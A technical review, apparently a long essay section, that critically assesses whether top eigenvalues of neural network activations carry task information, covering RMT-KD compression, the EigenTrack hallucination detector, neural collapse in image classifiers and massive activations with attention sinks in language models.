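The user can adjust the RMT-KD cutoff, even though the method's main attraction is a cutoff that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. The user can start the estimate of σ² from any quantile of the eigenvalues instead of the median, and a higher starting point removes more directions. Ettori reran the whole procedure with different quantiles. Below the 20% quantile, it removed less than 30% of the parameters. Between the 40% and 50% quantiles, it removed 60–80%, and accuracy fell by at most one or two points. Above the 60% quantile, accuracy dropped steeply, and on CIFAR-10 the parameter reduction levelled off near 90%.

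Changing the fit's starting point changed the result from removing a little of the network to removing most of it. If the Marchenko–Pastur curve fitted the spectrum well enough to determine σ², the fit would reach the same value wherever it started. Ettori recommends the 40–50% range because it gave the best balance of compression and accuracy, so the cutoff depends partly on task performance.

A rough calculation suggests how much the choice of σ² matters. For convolutional networks, Ettori counts each position in an image as a separate sample, so 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a layer of 256 channels on an 8 × 8 grid give 320,000 samples. γ is then 0.0008, and the edge is only about 6% above σ². If σ² stays near the median eigenvalue, close to half of the directions in a spread-out spectrum will exceed the edge, whatever they represent. Keeping half the directions in every layer would remove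 75% of the parameters in square weight matrices, and keeping 30% would remove 91%. These figures are close to the results of the quantile experiment, but the 47.7% reported for ResNet-50 in the main comparison is much lower than this calculation gives.

The spectra also fit the theory poorly in places. In BERT-base trained on the sentiment task, Ettori and colleagues found most eigenvalues of the embedding block near zero, with a few beyond the edge. Deeper layers had broader spectra that decayed smoothly, and a larger fraction of their eigenvalues exceeded the edge. They take this as a sign that task information accumulates with depth, and they advise cutting deep layers more cautiously. But a smooth decay has no gap where a cutoff could be placed, and unequal background variance would also put many eigenvalues above the edge. Ettori lists the random matrix assumptions among the limitations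 of the thesis and says their validity may vary across architectures and training methods.

One of those assumptions is that activations average zero, since the method doesn't subtract the mean before computing the covariance. Ettori justifies this by pointing to normalisation layers. In a transformer, however, LayerNorm makes the coordinates within each activation average zero, which doesn't guarantee that each coordinate averages zero over the dataset. If every token had the activation (1, −1), for example, the coordinates of each activation would average zero, but the average activation over the dataset would still be (1, −1). The first direction the method keeps may then be little more than the average activation.

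The RMT-KD paper calls the directions it keeps "causal", but it selects them by eigenvalue alone and never tests how changing one affects the output. It cites *EigenShield* (Darabi, Naik and colleagues, 2025) for this label, an earlier paper from the same group. EigenShield is a defence for vision-language models that also uses a robustness score to pick out causal eigenvectors. The RMT-KD paper cites Martin and Mahoney, among others, for the claim that activation spectra split into noise and structure. But Martin and Mahoney studied weight matrices, and they found no such split in larger networks.

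### Detecting hallucinations with EigenTrack

EigenTrack monitors a language model's activations as it generates text, without changing the model. At each new token, it joins the activations from several layers into one vector. It stacks the vectors for the most recent tokens into a matrix and computes the eigenvalues of their uncentred covariance. It then derives 22 statistics from the eigenvalues, including the sum of the five largest, the ratios between neighbouring ones, the entropy of the spectrum (high when variance is spread evenly) and the spectrum's distance from the Marchenko–Pastur curve. A small recurrent network, which retains information from earlier steps, uses these statistics to estimate whether the model is hallucinating, or producing fluent but unsupported text.

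Ettori and colleagues compared EigenTrack with four other detectors on three sizes of the LLaMA language model. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen factual one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Model | EigenTrack | HaloScope | LapEigvals | INSIDE | SelfCheckGPT |
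|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1B | 0.842 | 0.820 | 0.785 | 0.753 | 0.739 |
| LLaMA-3B | 0.861 | 0.827 | 0.819 | 0.831 | 0.804 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.894 | 0.861 | 0.871 | 0.810 | 0.809 |

EigenTrack scores 0.02 or 0.03 higher than the best rival method at each size. It learns from labelled examples of factual and hallucinated answers, whereas HaloScope learns from unlabelled model outputs and SelfCheckGPT only checks whether repeated answers agree. Some of EigenTrack's advantage may therefore come from the labels.

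How the group made those labels matters more. Ettori and colleagues took passages from HaluEval, a benchmark based on the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, and gave the model either the passage's own question or an unrelated one written by another language model. They labeled answers to the passage's own question as factual and answers to unrelated questions as hallucinated, and used a further language model to check consistency. Ettori's summary of the Milan thesis describes a slightly different scheme, in which half the questions could not be answered from the passage and a judge model classified each answer as hallucinated or not.

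Under either scheme, most hallucinated answers follow a question that doesn't fit the passage. A detector could therefore score well by recognising the mismatch, without detecting whether the answer is true. EigenTrack's accuracy rises sharply within the first few tokens and levels off after about 32. The group presents this as early warning of an error, but the mismatch is present before the first token, so a detector that recognised only the mismatch would also be expected to succeed early. Testing the detector on hallucinated answers to matching questions, and on correct refusals to answer mismatched ones, would distinguish the two explanations.

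### From the shape of a spectrum to its content

Even if EigenTrack detected hallucinations perfectly, that would not show that outlier eigenvectors hold task information, because all of its statistics come from eigenvalues, which don't depend on the eigenvectors' directions. If someone applied a different random rotation to each answer's activations, the eigenvectors would point in unrelated directions from one answer to the next, but the eigenvalues, the 22 statistics and the AUROC would all stay the same.

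The spectrum also differs from the one in RMT-KD because it describes how activations vary over a short stretch of one answer, instead of over a dataset. The results in the Milan summary use a window of 30 tokens, which gives at most 30 non-zero eigenvalues. A single layer of LLaMA-7B has 4,096 coordinates, so γ is about 137. Independent noise would put all 30 eigenvalues between about 114σ² and 161σ², and a direction would need extra variance of nearly 12σ² to stand out. Neighbouring tokens in a sentence are far from independent, so a departure from the curve for independent noise is unsurprising.

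The measured spectra don't clearly follow the theory. The group hypothesizes that factual answers have a few dominant directions and that hallucination makes the spectrum drift towards noise. As predicted, hallucinated answers had higher entropy and lay closer to the Marchenko–Pastur curve. But the sum of their five largest eigenvalues was also higher, and Ettori's thesis describes a large sum as a sign of structured representations. Because the sum isn't divided by the total variance, it would also rise if the activations varied more from token to token. The median eigenvalue was higher in hallucinated answers too, which fits this simpler explanation.

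The thesis is inconsistent about whether hallucination produces more or fewer outliers. It says that representations become "increasingly isotropic" during hallucination, which would mean fewer, but also that hallucination produces "correlated, low-rank perturbations", which would mean more. The recurrent classifier learns from labelled examples which way each statistic moves, so it could succeed in either case.

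The group also trained classifiers on every combination of three statistics. On LLaMA-7B, the best combination reached an AUROC of 0.789 and the worst 0.698, compared with 0.894 for all 22 statistics. The best combinations tended to include the leading eigenvalues, the gaps between eigenvalues and the distance from the noise curve. The weakest relied mostly on measures of the middle of the spectrum but still did much better than guessing. Large eigenvalues therefore help tell these two sets of answers apart, but other parts of the spectrum also differ between them.

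## Does training push class information into the largest eigenvalues?

Training a classifier pushes class information into the largest eigenvalues of its late layers. This is the best support for the popular view that the largest eigenvalues carry task information. Theorists have derived the effect in simple networks, and measurements on image classifiers broadly agree. The support is weaker for early layers, for images outside the training set, and for tasks other than the one the network learned.

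### How one training step creates an outlier

*High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) works out how the first step of training changes a small network. The network passes an input x with d coordinates through one layer of N neurons. Neuron i applies an activation function to the inner product of x and a random weight vector w_i, and the network sums the results, each multiplied by a random weight a_i, to get its output. The inputs are Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction, so any direction that training singles out must come from the labels.

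A gradient step changes w_i by an average over the training examples. Each example contributes its input x, multiplied by the network's error on that example, by a_i and by the slope of the activation function at the neuron's current value. Before training, the output is close to zero, so the error is close to the label y. In a large network, replacing the slope with its average changes the step very little. The change in w_i is then approximately

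h a_i g, where g = (1/n) Σ y x.

Here the sum runs over all n training examples, and h is the learning rate times the average slope. Since g is the same for every neuron, all the weight vectors move along one line, though by different amounts. The change to the weight matrix is therefore nearly rank one, meaning it is close to a column of numbers multiplied by a row.

That line points roughly towards the target. If the label is the input's position along some direction β (y = β·x), g approaches β as the number of examples grows. With finitely many examples, g also contains sampling error, which adds about d/n to its squared length.

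The step has to be large enough to show up in the spectrum. For a layer with as many neurons as input coordinates, the formula of Ba and colleagues gives an outlier in the weights only if s, which is h times the length of g, exceeds 1. If the columns of W are the neurons' weight vectors, the outlier eigenvalue of WWᵀ is then (1 + s²)²/s², while the bulk still ends at 4, as before the step. With four training examples per input coordinate and h = 2, s² is 4 × 1.25 = 5, so the outlier is at 7.2. Its eigenvector has a squared cosine of 0.64 with β. With h = 0.8, s² is only 0.8, so there is no outlier.

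The network still learns from the smaller step. Ba and colleagues fitted a regularised linear readout to the layer's activations before and after the step, and proved that the step reduces the readout's error on new data at any positive learning rate of this scale. The only other condition is that the target and the activation function both have a linear part. A layer can therefore gain task information before any outlier appears in its weights.

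An outlier can also appear when the network has learned nothing useful. Suppose the label depends on the absolute value of β·x, shifted and scaled to have mean zero and variance one. Opposite positions along β then have the same labels, so the average of yx tends to zero and g is only sampling error, with a squared length of d/n = 0.25. With h = 4, s² is 4, and the weights have an outlier at 6.25, but its eigenvector has a squared cosine of zero with β. The outlier comes from a chance correlation between the training inputs and their labels.

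### From weights to activations

For an odd activation function such as tanh, an outlier eigenvalue in the weights also produces one in the activations. The activation covariance is approximately μ₁²WᵀW + μ₂²I, where μ₁ is the average slope of the activation function and μ₂² is the variance left over after the best straight-line fit. WᵀW has the same non-zero eigenvalues as WWᵀ. If μ₁² is 0.8 and μ₂² is 0.2, the weight outlier at 7.2 produces an activation outlier at about 5.96, while the bulk ends at about 3.4.

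This is the true covariance, but an analyst has only a finite sample. Ba and colleagues conjectured that the outlier would still appear in a sample, and Wang and colleagues proved it two years later for a fixed number of training steps. The learned direction appears as an outlier in the sample only if the training steps are large enough to produce an outlier in the weights and the analyst records enough inputs for it to stand out from sampling noise in the activations.

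When both conditions hold, an input's position along PC1 correlates with its label. Wang and colleagues proved this for inputs not used in training, so memorisation can't explain it. In their simulations, the correlation grew with the number of gradient steps and training examples.

In this setting, PC1 captures the linear part of the target. Ba and colleagues showed that at these learning rates, a linear readout from the trained layer can't beat the best linear predictor on the raw inputs. With much larger steps it can, for some targets, but then the outliers no longer separate cleanly from the bulk. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues analysed one such step in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features* (2024). The change to the weights was still close to rank one, but it altered the shape of the whole activation spectrum, including its tail.

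A single direction can do this because the activation function is nonlinear. After a large step, an input's position along β moves each neuron to a steeper or flatter part of its activation function. That changes how strongly the neuron responds to every other direction of the input, so the variance changes in the bulk as well. Training can therefore change the bulk even in a two-layer network with one direction to learn.

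### Outliers that come from the data

Real inputs have outlier eigenvalues even before training. Wang and colleagues also found that, in a deep network with random weights, an outlier either survives each layer or merges into the bulk. The eigenvectors of the surviving outliers align less with the original pattern in the data after each layer. Later random layers never restore what an earlier one lost, although wider layers lose less.

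Training can reverse this decline. In a simulation with one class direction in the data, 50 steps of gradient descent made the alignment between the class labels and the top eigenvector increase with depth. Comparing a trained network with an untrained copy therefore separates what training added from what was already in the data.

The result on random layers applies to any suitable outlier in the data, whatever it represents, so an outlier in an early layer may simply reflect what varies most in the photographs.

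Training without labels favours the directions in which the inputs vary most. *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* (Refinetti and Goldt, 2022) studied networks that learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow layer. These networks learned the principal components of their inputs one after another, starting with the one with the largest eigenvalue. Their error fell in steps, with a plateau before each new component.

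The argument that training pushes class information into the largest eigenvalues depends on the labels. An autoencoder, which has no labels, is trained to reproduce as much of the variation as possible, so the top directions are relevant to its task by definition. But if brightness varies more than the difference between cats and dogs, an autoencoder trained on pet photographs will learn brightness first.

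### Longer training and more outputs

*Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) extends the theory from the first steps to longer training in deep networks, but it covers weight matrices, not activations. In its theory of very wide networks, the bulk keeps its Marchenko–Pastur shape throughout training while a limited number of outliers separate from it. Convolutional networks with widths from 256 to 2,048 behaved this way over thousands of training steps on CIFAR-10.

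The description of a fixed bulk with a few outliers didn't hold on larger tasks. In a network trained on ImageNet, the bulk moved left and grew a tail on the right. The change was more pronounced in GPT-style language models trained on 4 billion tokens of web text, and Lauditi and colleagues conclude that the description doesn't fit those weights well.

They attribute the difference to the number of outputs. Each output adds its own rank-one terms to the weight update, so a network with ten classes changes its weights along relatively few directions. The language models chose among about 50,000 tokens, and one of them had a hidden width of only 768. With far more outputs than dimensions, the updates can change the weights in every direction, leaving no untouched bulk. Lauditi and colleagues reproduced the effect in a linear network whose number of outputs grows in proportion to its width,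 but their analysis covers only one training step.

These results make it risky to assume that the theory for networks with few outputs applies to language models. They don't rule out clear outliers in a language model's activations, though, because a layer's activation covariance also depends on its inputs.

### Neural collapse

The clearest evidence that class information ends up in the directions with the largest eigenvalues comes from the last layer of image classifiers. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training networks long after the networks stopped making mistakes on the training images. They used three families of architecture and seven datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with equal numbers of images per class.

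As training continued, the activations of each class shrank towards their class average. With the overall average subtracted, the class averages approached equal lengths, and the angles between them approached the same value, the largest possible. The weight vectors of the final classifier lined up with these centred averages. Eventually, the network in effect assigned each image to the class with the nearest average.

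This geometry determines the number and size of the outliers. Suppose there are C equally common classes and collapse is complete. Let m_c be the average of class c minus the overall average, and let L be the common length of the m_c.

1. Every activation now equals its class average, so the covariance is (1/C) Σ m_c m_cᵀ. If M is the matrix with the m_c as its columns, this equals (1/C)MMᵀ.
2. MMᵀ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as MᵀM, a C × C table of inner products between the class averages. Its diagonal entries are L².
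3. The m_c sum to zero, because the overall average has been subtracted. The inner products in each row of the table therefore sum to zero as well. Since the angles are all equal, every off-diagonal entry must be −L²/(C − 1).
4. This table multiplies the vector (1, 1, …, 1) by zero. It multiplies any vector whose entries sum to zero by L² + L²/(C − 1), which is L²C/(C − 1). There are C − 1 independent vectors of that kind.
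5. Dividing by C gives the covariance C − 1 equal eigenvalues of L²/(C − 1). All its other eigenvalues are zero.

With ten classes, nine eigenvalues are non-zero. Each equals L²/9 and explains 11.1% of the variance. In a layer with 512 coordinates, the other 503 eigenvalues would be zero. Real networks only approach this limit, so some variation within each class remains and produces many small eigenvalues.

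Because the nine eigenvalues are equal, any set of orthogonal axes within the nine-dimensional subspace is an equally valid choice of principal components. Small departures from symmetry determine which direction becomes PC1. The subspace as a whole separates the classes, but there is no reason to expect PC1 to represent a particular class or a recognisable contrast such as animals against vehicles.

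In this last layer, the top directions are task-relevant in both senses. They predict the correct class, and the network uses them, because its classifier's weight vectors lie in the subspace these directions span. In the fully collapsed limit, moving an activation at right angles to that subspace does not change the differences between class scores.

The same geometry needs at least C − 1 dimensions, so it can't fit in a language model with 50,000 possible next tokens and 768 coordinates per activation. Many language models also see most of their training text no more than once. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) point out that networks trained for less than one pass through the data don't collapse, because they never fit their training examples exactly.

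### Class outliers by layer

Neural collapse describes the last layer. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) looks for where class outliers first appear by measuring the activations in every layer of an eight-layer fully connected network trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each.

To test whether the outliers came from the classes, Papyan computed the uncentred matrix for each layer and compared its eigenvalues before and after removing every direction spanned by the ten class averages. In the deeper layers, the ten largest eigenvalues fell back towards the bulk, while the rest hardly changed. The largest of the ten came from the overall average. Centring would have removed it, leaving the nine that the collapse calculation predicts.

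In the early layers, by contrast, the differences between class averages were too small to produce outliers, and the largest eigenvalues had some other source. The class outliers emerged gradually from the bulk in deeper layers. Their sizes also became more equal, as they would on the way to full collapse.

This is much stronger evidence than a count of outliers, because it ties the eigenvectors to the labels. But it supports the popular reading only in certain layers. In an early layer of Papyan's network, keeping only the top directions would have selected for something other than class.

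### The same spectrum from random labels

Collapse doesn't require meaningful labels. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse* explains why, using a simplified model from earlier theoretical work. The model treats the last-layer activations as free variables that can take any value, and optimises them together with the final classifier. This is a reasonable approximation for a network large enough to fit any training set.

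In that model, the best arrangement depends only on which training examples share a label, so shuffling the labels among the images gives the same geometry with different images at each point. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) also reports collapse in networks trained on random labels.

Suppose a network is trained on images assigned at random to ten equally common classes. If it collapsed fully, it would have nine equal eigenvalues on its training images, just like a network trained on the true labels, and Papyan's test would also attribute its outliers to the class averages. Yet its accuracy on new images would be about 10%, no better than guessing. The outliers would carry class information only about the training images, whose labels the network had memorised.

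### New images and new tasks

Even with true labels, collapse on the training images doesn't extend fully to new ones. Hui and colleagues measured collapse as the variance within classes divided by the variance between them, which is zero at full collapse. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this ratio approached zero on the training images but not on the test images. The ratio would also stay above zero if the test images all gathered at the ten points but some gathered at the wrong one. Hui and colleagues therefore also measured how close each image came to the nearest of ten cluster centres, and that measure didn't approach zero either.

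Collapse on training images and collapse on test images can change in opposite directions. When Hui and colleagues increased the training set from 12,500 images to 50,000, the ratio fell on test images but rose on training images. They compared the networks after a finite amount of training, and expect the training ratio to reach zero eventually for any number of images.

Computing the spectrum from training images therefore overestimates how much of the variance the classes explain. On new images, activations vary more within each class, and the class outliers stand out less from that variation.

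Researchers disagree about whether collapse helps a network classify new images. Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy and resistance to adversarial noise improved as collapse progressed, and they attributed both improvements to the symmetric geometry. Hui and colleagues argue that collapse on the training set is neither necessary nor sufficient for good test accuracy. The random-label result supports their claim that it is not sufficient. The improvements that Papyan and colleagues measured are compatible with Hui and colleagues' argument, because longer training could have caused both the collapse and the better accuracy.

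Collapse can be harmful for other tasks. Hui and colleagues describe a network trained to sort ten kinds of image into two groups of five, such as animals and objects. If all images collapsed to two points, one for each group, no classifier using those activations could identify the ten kinds with more than 20% accuracy, because it would have to guess among five. The covariance would have a single non-zero eigenvalue. Under the popular reading, this would be a perfect separation of signal from noise, but only for the two-way task.

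Collapse is incomplete in real networks, so some of the differences between a frog and a horse may survive as variation within the animal class. Those differences would lie in low-variance directions, and a method that kept only the outliers would discard them.

Hui and colleagues tested a version of this example. They trained a ResNet-18 to separate four kinds of vehicle from four kinds of animal in CIFAR-10, saved it at several stages, and retrained each copy to recognise all eight kinds. Copies that had collapsed more before retraining reached lower final accuracy. They found the same pattern in a smaller network that first learned to tell odd digits from even ones and then to recognise all ten digits. However, networks collapse more the longer they train, so these experiments don't separate the effect of collapse from other effects of long training.

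*The Tunnel Effect* (2023) reports that very large image classifiers, such as a VGG19 trained on CIFAR-10, split into two parts. The early layers build a representation of the image, and the remaining layers, called the tunnel, compress it. The tunnel adds little to the network's accuracy and makes the network perform worse on data unlike the training set. If compression makes the class outliers more prominent, as Papyan's measurements by depth suggest, the layers that best fit the popular reading may be among those that add least to accuracy.

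### Classifying images from the top components

Discarding all but the top directions and then trying to classify the images is the most direct test of how much class information those directions hold. Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) did this in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, using a ResNet-18 with 92.5% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. They recorded its activations after the initial pooling layer and each of its eight blocks. They then rescaled every coordinate to unit variance, which removes outlier dimensions, and projected the activations onto varying numbers of top components.

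They then trained three simple classifiers on what remained. One assigned each image to the most common class among its ten nearest neighbours, and another assigned it to the class whose average was nearest. The third was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which fits flat boundaries to separate the classes by a wide margin.

In the last four blocks, the accuracy of all three classifiers rose steeply over the first ten components, reached that of the full network and then stayed level. In the last three blocks, two or three components were enough to reach 90% of the best accuracy. Across the second half of the network, the components needed for that accuracy explained only 20% to 40% of the variance.

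Neural collapse accounts for these numbers well. With ten fully collapsed classes, two or three of the nine equal components would explain 22% or 33% of the variance. Ten tight clusters usually stay distinct when projected onto two or three dimensions, so a classifier could still tell most of them apart. The remaining six or seven components would also separate the classes, so they wouldn't be noise even though a classifier can do without them.

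In the first four blocks, the accuracy of the nearest-average classifier levelled off at about 100 components. The nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy peaked at around the same number and then fell considerably. But the SVM kept improving as Harley and colleagues added components, and it did best with the unreduced activations. They conclude that the low-variance directions contain "meaningful information and not just noise".

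Both classifiers other than the SVM rely on distance, which is a more likely reason for the disagreement than linearity. Harley and colleagues call the SVM the only linear method of the three, but the nearest-average classifier also has flat boundaries between classes. A direction with little variance contributes little to the distance between two images, however well it separates the classes. The distance-based classifiers therefore nearly ignore low-variance directions by design, whereas an SVM can give them large weights. That the distance-based classifiers level off at 100 components doesn't show that the class information ends there.

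The study covers one network and one dataset, and it doesn't compare the trained network with an untrained one. That comparison matters because, as Harley and colleagues note, Ansuini and colleagues had found a similar pattern in trained and untrained networks when counting the components needed to explain 90% of the variance at each layer. The SVM's accuracy also can't show whether the ResNet's later layers use the class information in the low-variance directions of the early blocks.

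## What do the largest eigenvalues of language models represent?

In the middle layers of most language models, the largest eigenvalue comes mainly from a few tokens, usually including the first, where the model stores huge and nearly constant values. The attention mechanism relies on these values and the model can't work without them, but they carry almost no information about the text.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the largest eigenvalue in ten language models. They recorded the residual stream halfway through each model on Wikipedia text and subtracted the average activation. The first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. By comparison, it would hold 11% in the last layer of an image classifier with ten fully collapsed classes.

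### Massive activations and attention sinks

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls the values responsible "massive activations". In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, a typical activation has a magnitude of about 0.2, but a few exceed 1,000. These occur in only two of the 4,096 coordinates and at only two tokens: the first token of the text, and the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, they occur only at the first token. In some other models, they also occur at commas and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

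Research since then has traced how they arise and what they do.

1. A token in these models can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token has no earlier ones, so attention applies the same fixed linear transformation to it in every prompt. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), this moves its activation towards a particular trigger direction. Full stops and line breaks can end up there too, because several attention heads make them attend mostly to themselves.
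2. In an early layer, a feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) turns the trigger direction into huge values in a few fixed coordinates. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that this happens abruptly, within one layer, and makes the token hundreds or thousands of times larger than the others.
3. The residual stream carries the values through the middle layers almost unchanged. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this as a sign that no later block adds to them.
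4. Each layer rescales the activation to a standard size before attention. With a few coordinates so large, rescaling shrinks all the others to almost nothing, and the token presents nearly the same input to the attention heads in every text.
5. Attention heads in the later layers put most of their attention on this token.
6. The last few layers shrink the massive values again before the model predicts the next token.

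In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) call the concentration of attention in step 5 an attention sink. They attribute this to the fact that a head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head has to distribute its full weight even when no earlier token is relevant. Every later token can attend to the first one, so heads easily learn to put the surplus weight there. Sun and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B, the sink tokens add nearly the same vector to the attention output at every position, so they act as a constant bias.

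Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the words at the start of the text matter. They ran Llama-2-13B on a book while letting it attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens, and its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) was 5,158. When they kept the book's first four tokens along with the latest 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model needed some tokens at the start, but it hardly mattered which ones.

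Massive activations seem to help create attention sinks. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that the activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. Holding three massive coordinates at fixed low values throughout the network reduced the average attention on the first token from 0.675 to 0.049, but barely changed attention to the current and previous tokens. The paper adds that the causal relationship depends on the architecture.

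A sink doesn't strictly require a massive activation, however. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a change to the training gradients suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place. Massive activations are also avoidable. Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learnable key and value in each attention head, which gave the model an explicit constant to attend to. It performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a related result for Pythia-410M, in which a gate on the output of attention weakened the sinks and cut the largest token norm from 727 to 187. (The norm is the length of the activation vector.)

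### How one token produces a dominant eigenvalue

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that a single large token is enough to dominate the spectrum. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the activations of one prompt. Let M be the squared norm of the first token and R the sum of the squared norms of the others. The largest eigenvalue of the uncentred matrix XᵀX is then at least

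M + αR,

where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other tokens line up with the first. The proof is short. The largest eigenvalue is the greatest sum of squared projections that any single direction can achieve. The direction of the first token collects all of M and a share α of R, so the best direction must do at least as well.

Suppose a prompt has 128 tokens, and the first token's activation has norm 100 while the others have norm 1. Even if the others are all at right angles to the first, the first token's direction accounts for 10,000 of the total squared norm of 10,127, or 98.7%. If the other activations average to zero, the overall mean lies along the first token's direction and has length 100/128, or 0.78. Subtracting this mean still leaves the first token far from the others, and PC1 still explains 98.7% of the variance.

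The largest activations are nearly constant from one text to another. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that the largest one averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. But within each text, the first token has these activations and most other tokens don't. This variation between tokens lets them dominate the covariance matrix, so PC1 mainly reflects the difference between sink tokens and ordinary ones.

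The theorem matches what happens in real models. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the spectrum collapses towards a single direction in the same layers where the norm of the first token jumps. In LLaMA3-8B, they removed what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token. The first token's norm then stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms, no attention sink formed, and the entropy of the spectrum stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

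They interpret the collapse as compression, in which the middle layers keep high-level context in a few directions and discard redundant detail. Their theorem doesn't support this interpretation, because multiplying the first row of X by 1,000 would make the entropy collapse without changing any other token's activation. The entropy can therefore be low even if the ordinary tokens aren't compressed at all, so testing for compression requires computing the spectrum without the sink tokens.

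### The spectrum depends on how the data are cut

Delisle and Tan recomputed PC1's share of the variance after leaving out the first position of each text.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2 and Llama, one token per text accounts for nearly all of PC1's dominance. The other tokens vary along many directions, none of which holds more than 4% of the variance. In Pythia and Qwen, massive activations also occur at other positions, so PC1 remains dominant.

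The result for Llama also depends on the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker, a special token that its tokenizer places before every text. Without the marker, PC1 held 98% of the variance, and leaving out the first position reduced that only to 91%. *House of Cards* (2024) describes a similar shift in Mistral-7B, whose massive activations sit on the BOS marker if the text starts with one and on the first full stop otherwise. In Gemma-2-2B, Delisle and Tan found that leaving out special tokens such as BOS reduced PC1's share from 77% to 15%.

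PC1's share of the variance also depends on the length of the texts. In the middle of Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held 88% of the variance when they cut the text into pieces of 128 tokens, 67% with pieces of 512, and 33% when they joined texts into contexts of 2,049 tokens.

Most of this drop would be expected if every context contained the same number of massive tokens, whatever its length. Their share of all tokens would then be inversely proportional to context length, and so, roughly, should the ratio of PC1's variance to the remaining variance. At 128 tokens the ratio is 88 to 12, or about 7. Dividing it by 4 predicts that PC1's share of the variance is 64% at 512 tokens, and dividing it by 16 predicts 31% at 2,049. Both predictions are within three percentage points of the measured values.

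These choices affect any method based on explained variance. In GPT-2, keeping enough directions to explain 90% of the variance means keeping only one if the data include the first token, and many if they don't. Some researchers routinely discard that token. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) lists it among the "likely artifacts" removed before measurement. Two papers can therefore correctly report very different spectra for the same model.

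PC1's dominance nevertheless comes from training. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that its share of the variance rose from 5% at the embedding to 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3, counting from zero. It stayed near that level through the middle layers and was back down to 6% after the final normalisation. In three untrained copies of the model, it never exceeded about 5%. Comparison with an untrained network helped to separate learned structure from inherited structure in image classifiers. Here it would correctly identify the outlier as learned, although what the model learned is a way to manage its own attention.

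### Removing PC1 and putting back an average

To find out what PC1 does, Delisle and Tan replaced each token's coefficient along PC1 (its position along that direction) at the middle layer and let the rest of the model run normally. In one version, every token received the overall average coefficient. In another, each token received the average for its position in the text, so all first tokens shared one value, all second tokens another, and so on. They computed the averages on separate articles. As controls, they removed PC2 or a random direction instead. The table gives each model's average loss without any edit, in nats (the unit of loss based on natural logarithms), and the change in loss from each edit.

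| Model | Unedited loss | PC1 at overall mean | PC1 at position mean | PC2 removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | +0.799 | +0.004 | +0.290 | +0.009 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.975 | +0.223 | +0.079 | +0.022 | +0.011 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.149 | +0.545 | +0.143 | +0.025 | +0.013 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.968 | +0.411 | +0.303 | +0.078 | +0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.600 | +2.010 | 0.000 | +0.147 | −0.001 |
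| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.578 | +5.865 | +1.859 | −0.003 | +0.007 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.004 | +0.184 | +0.003 | −0.023 | +0.001 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.759 | +0.330 | +0.002 | −0.094 | 0.000 |

Setting PC1 to its overall mean damaged every model. Llama's loss rose from 2.600 to 4.610, which multiplies its perplexity by about 7.5. Removing a random direction had almost no effect, so the damage is specific to PC1. By this test, PC1 is task-relevant in the sense that the network uses it to produce its output.

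But replacing each token's PC1 value with the average for its position, computed from other articles, left Llama's loss unchanged at 2.600. GPT-2's loss was 3.933 with the position average, compared with 3.929 unedited and 4.728 with the overall mean. Both Gemma models stayed within 0.003 nats of their unedited loss. These four models therefore barely use PC1's variation beyond position to predict the next token.

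A network can therefore depend on a direction that carries no information about the text. Ablation alone can't distinguish a necessary constant from necessary information, because removing either does as much harm. Sun and colleagues had found the same thing on a smaller scale. Setting the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to zero in a single layer made its perplexity infinite and cut its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values changed neither noticeably.

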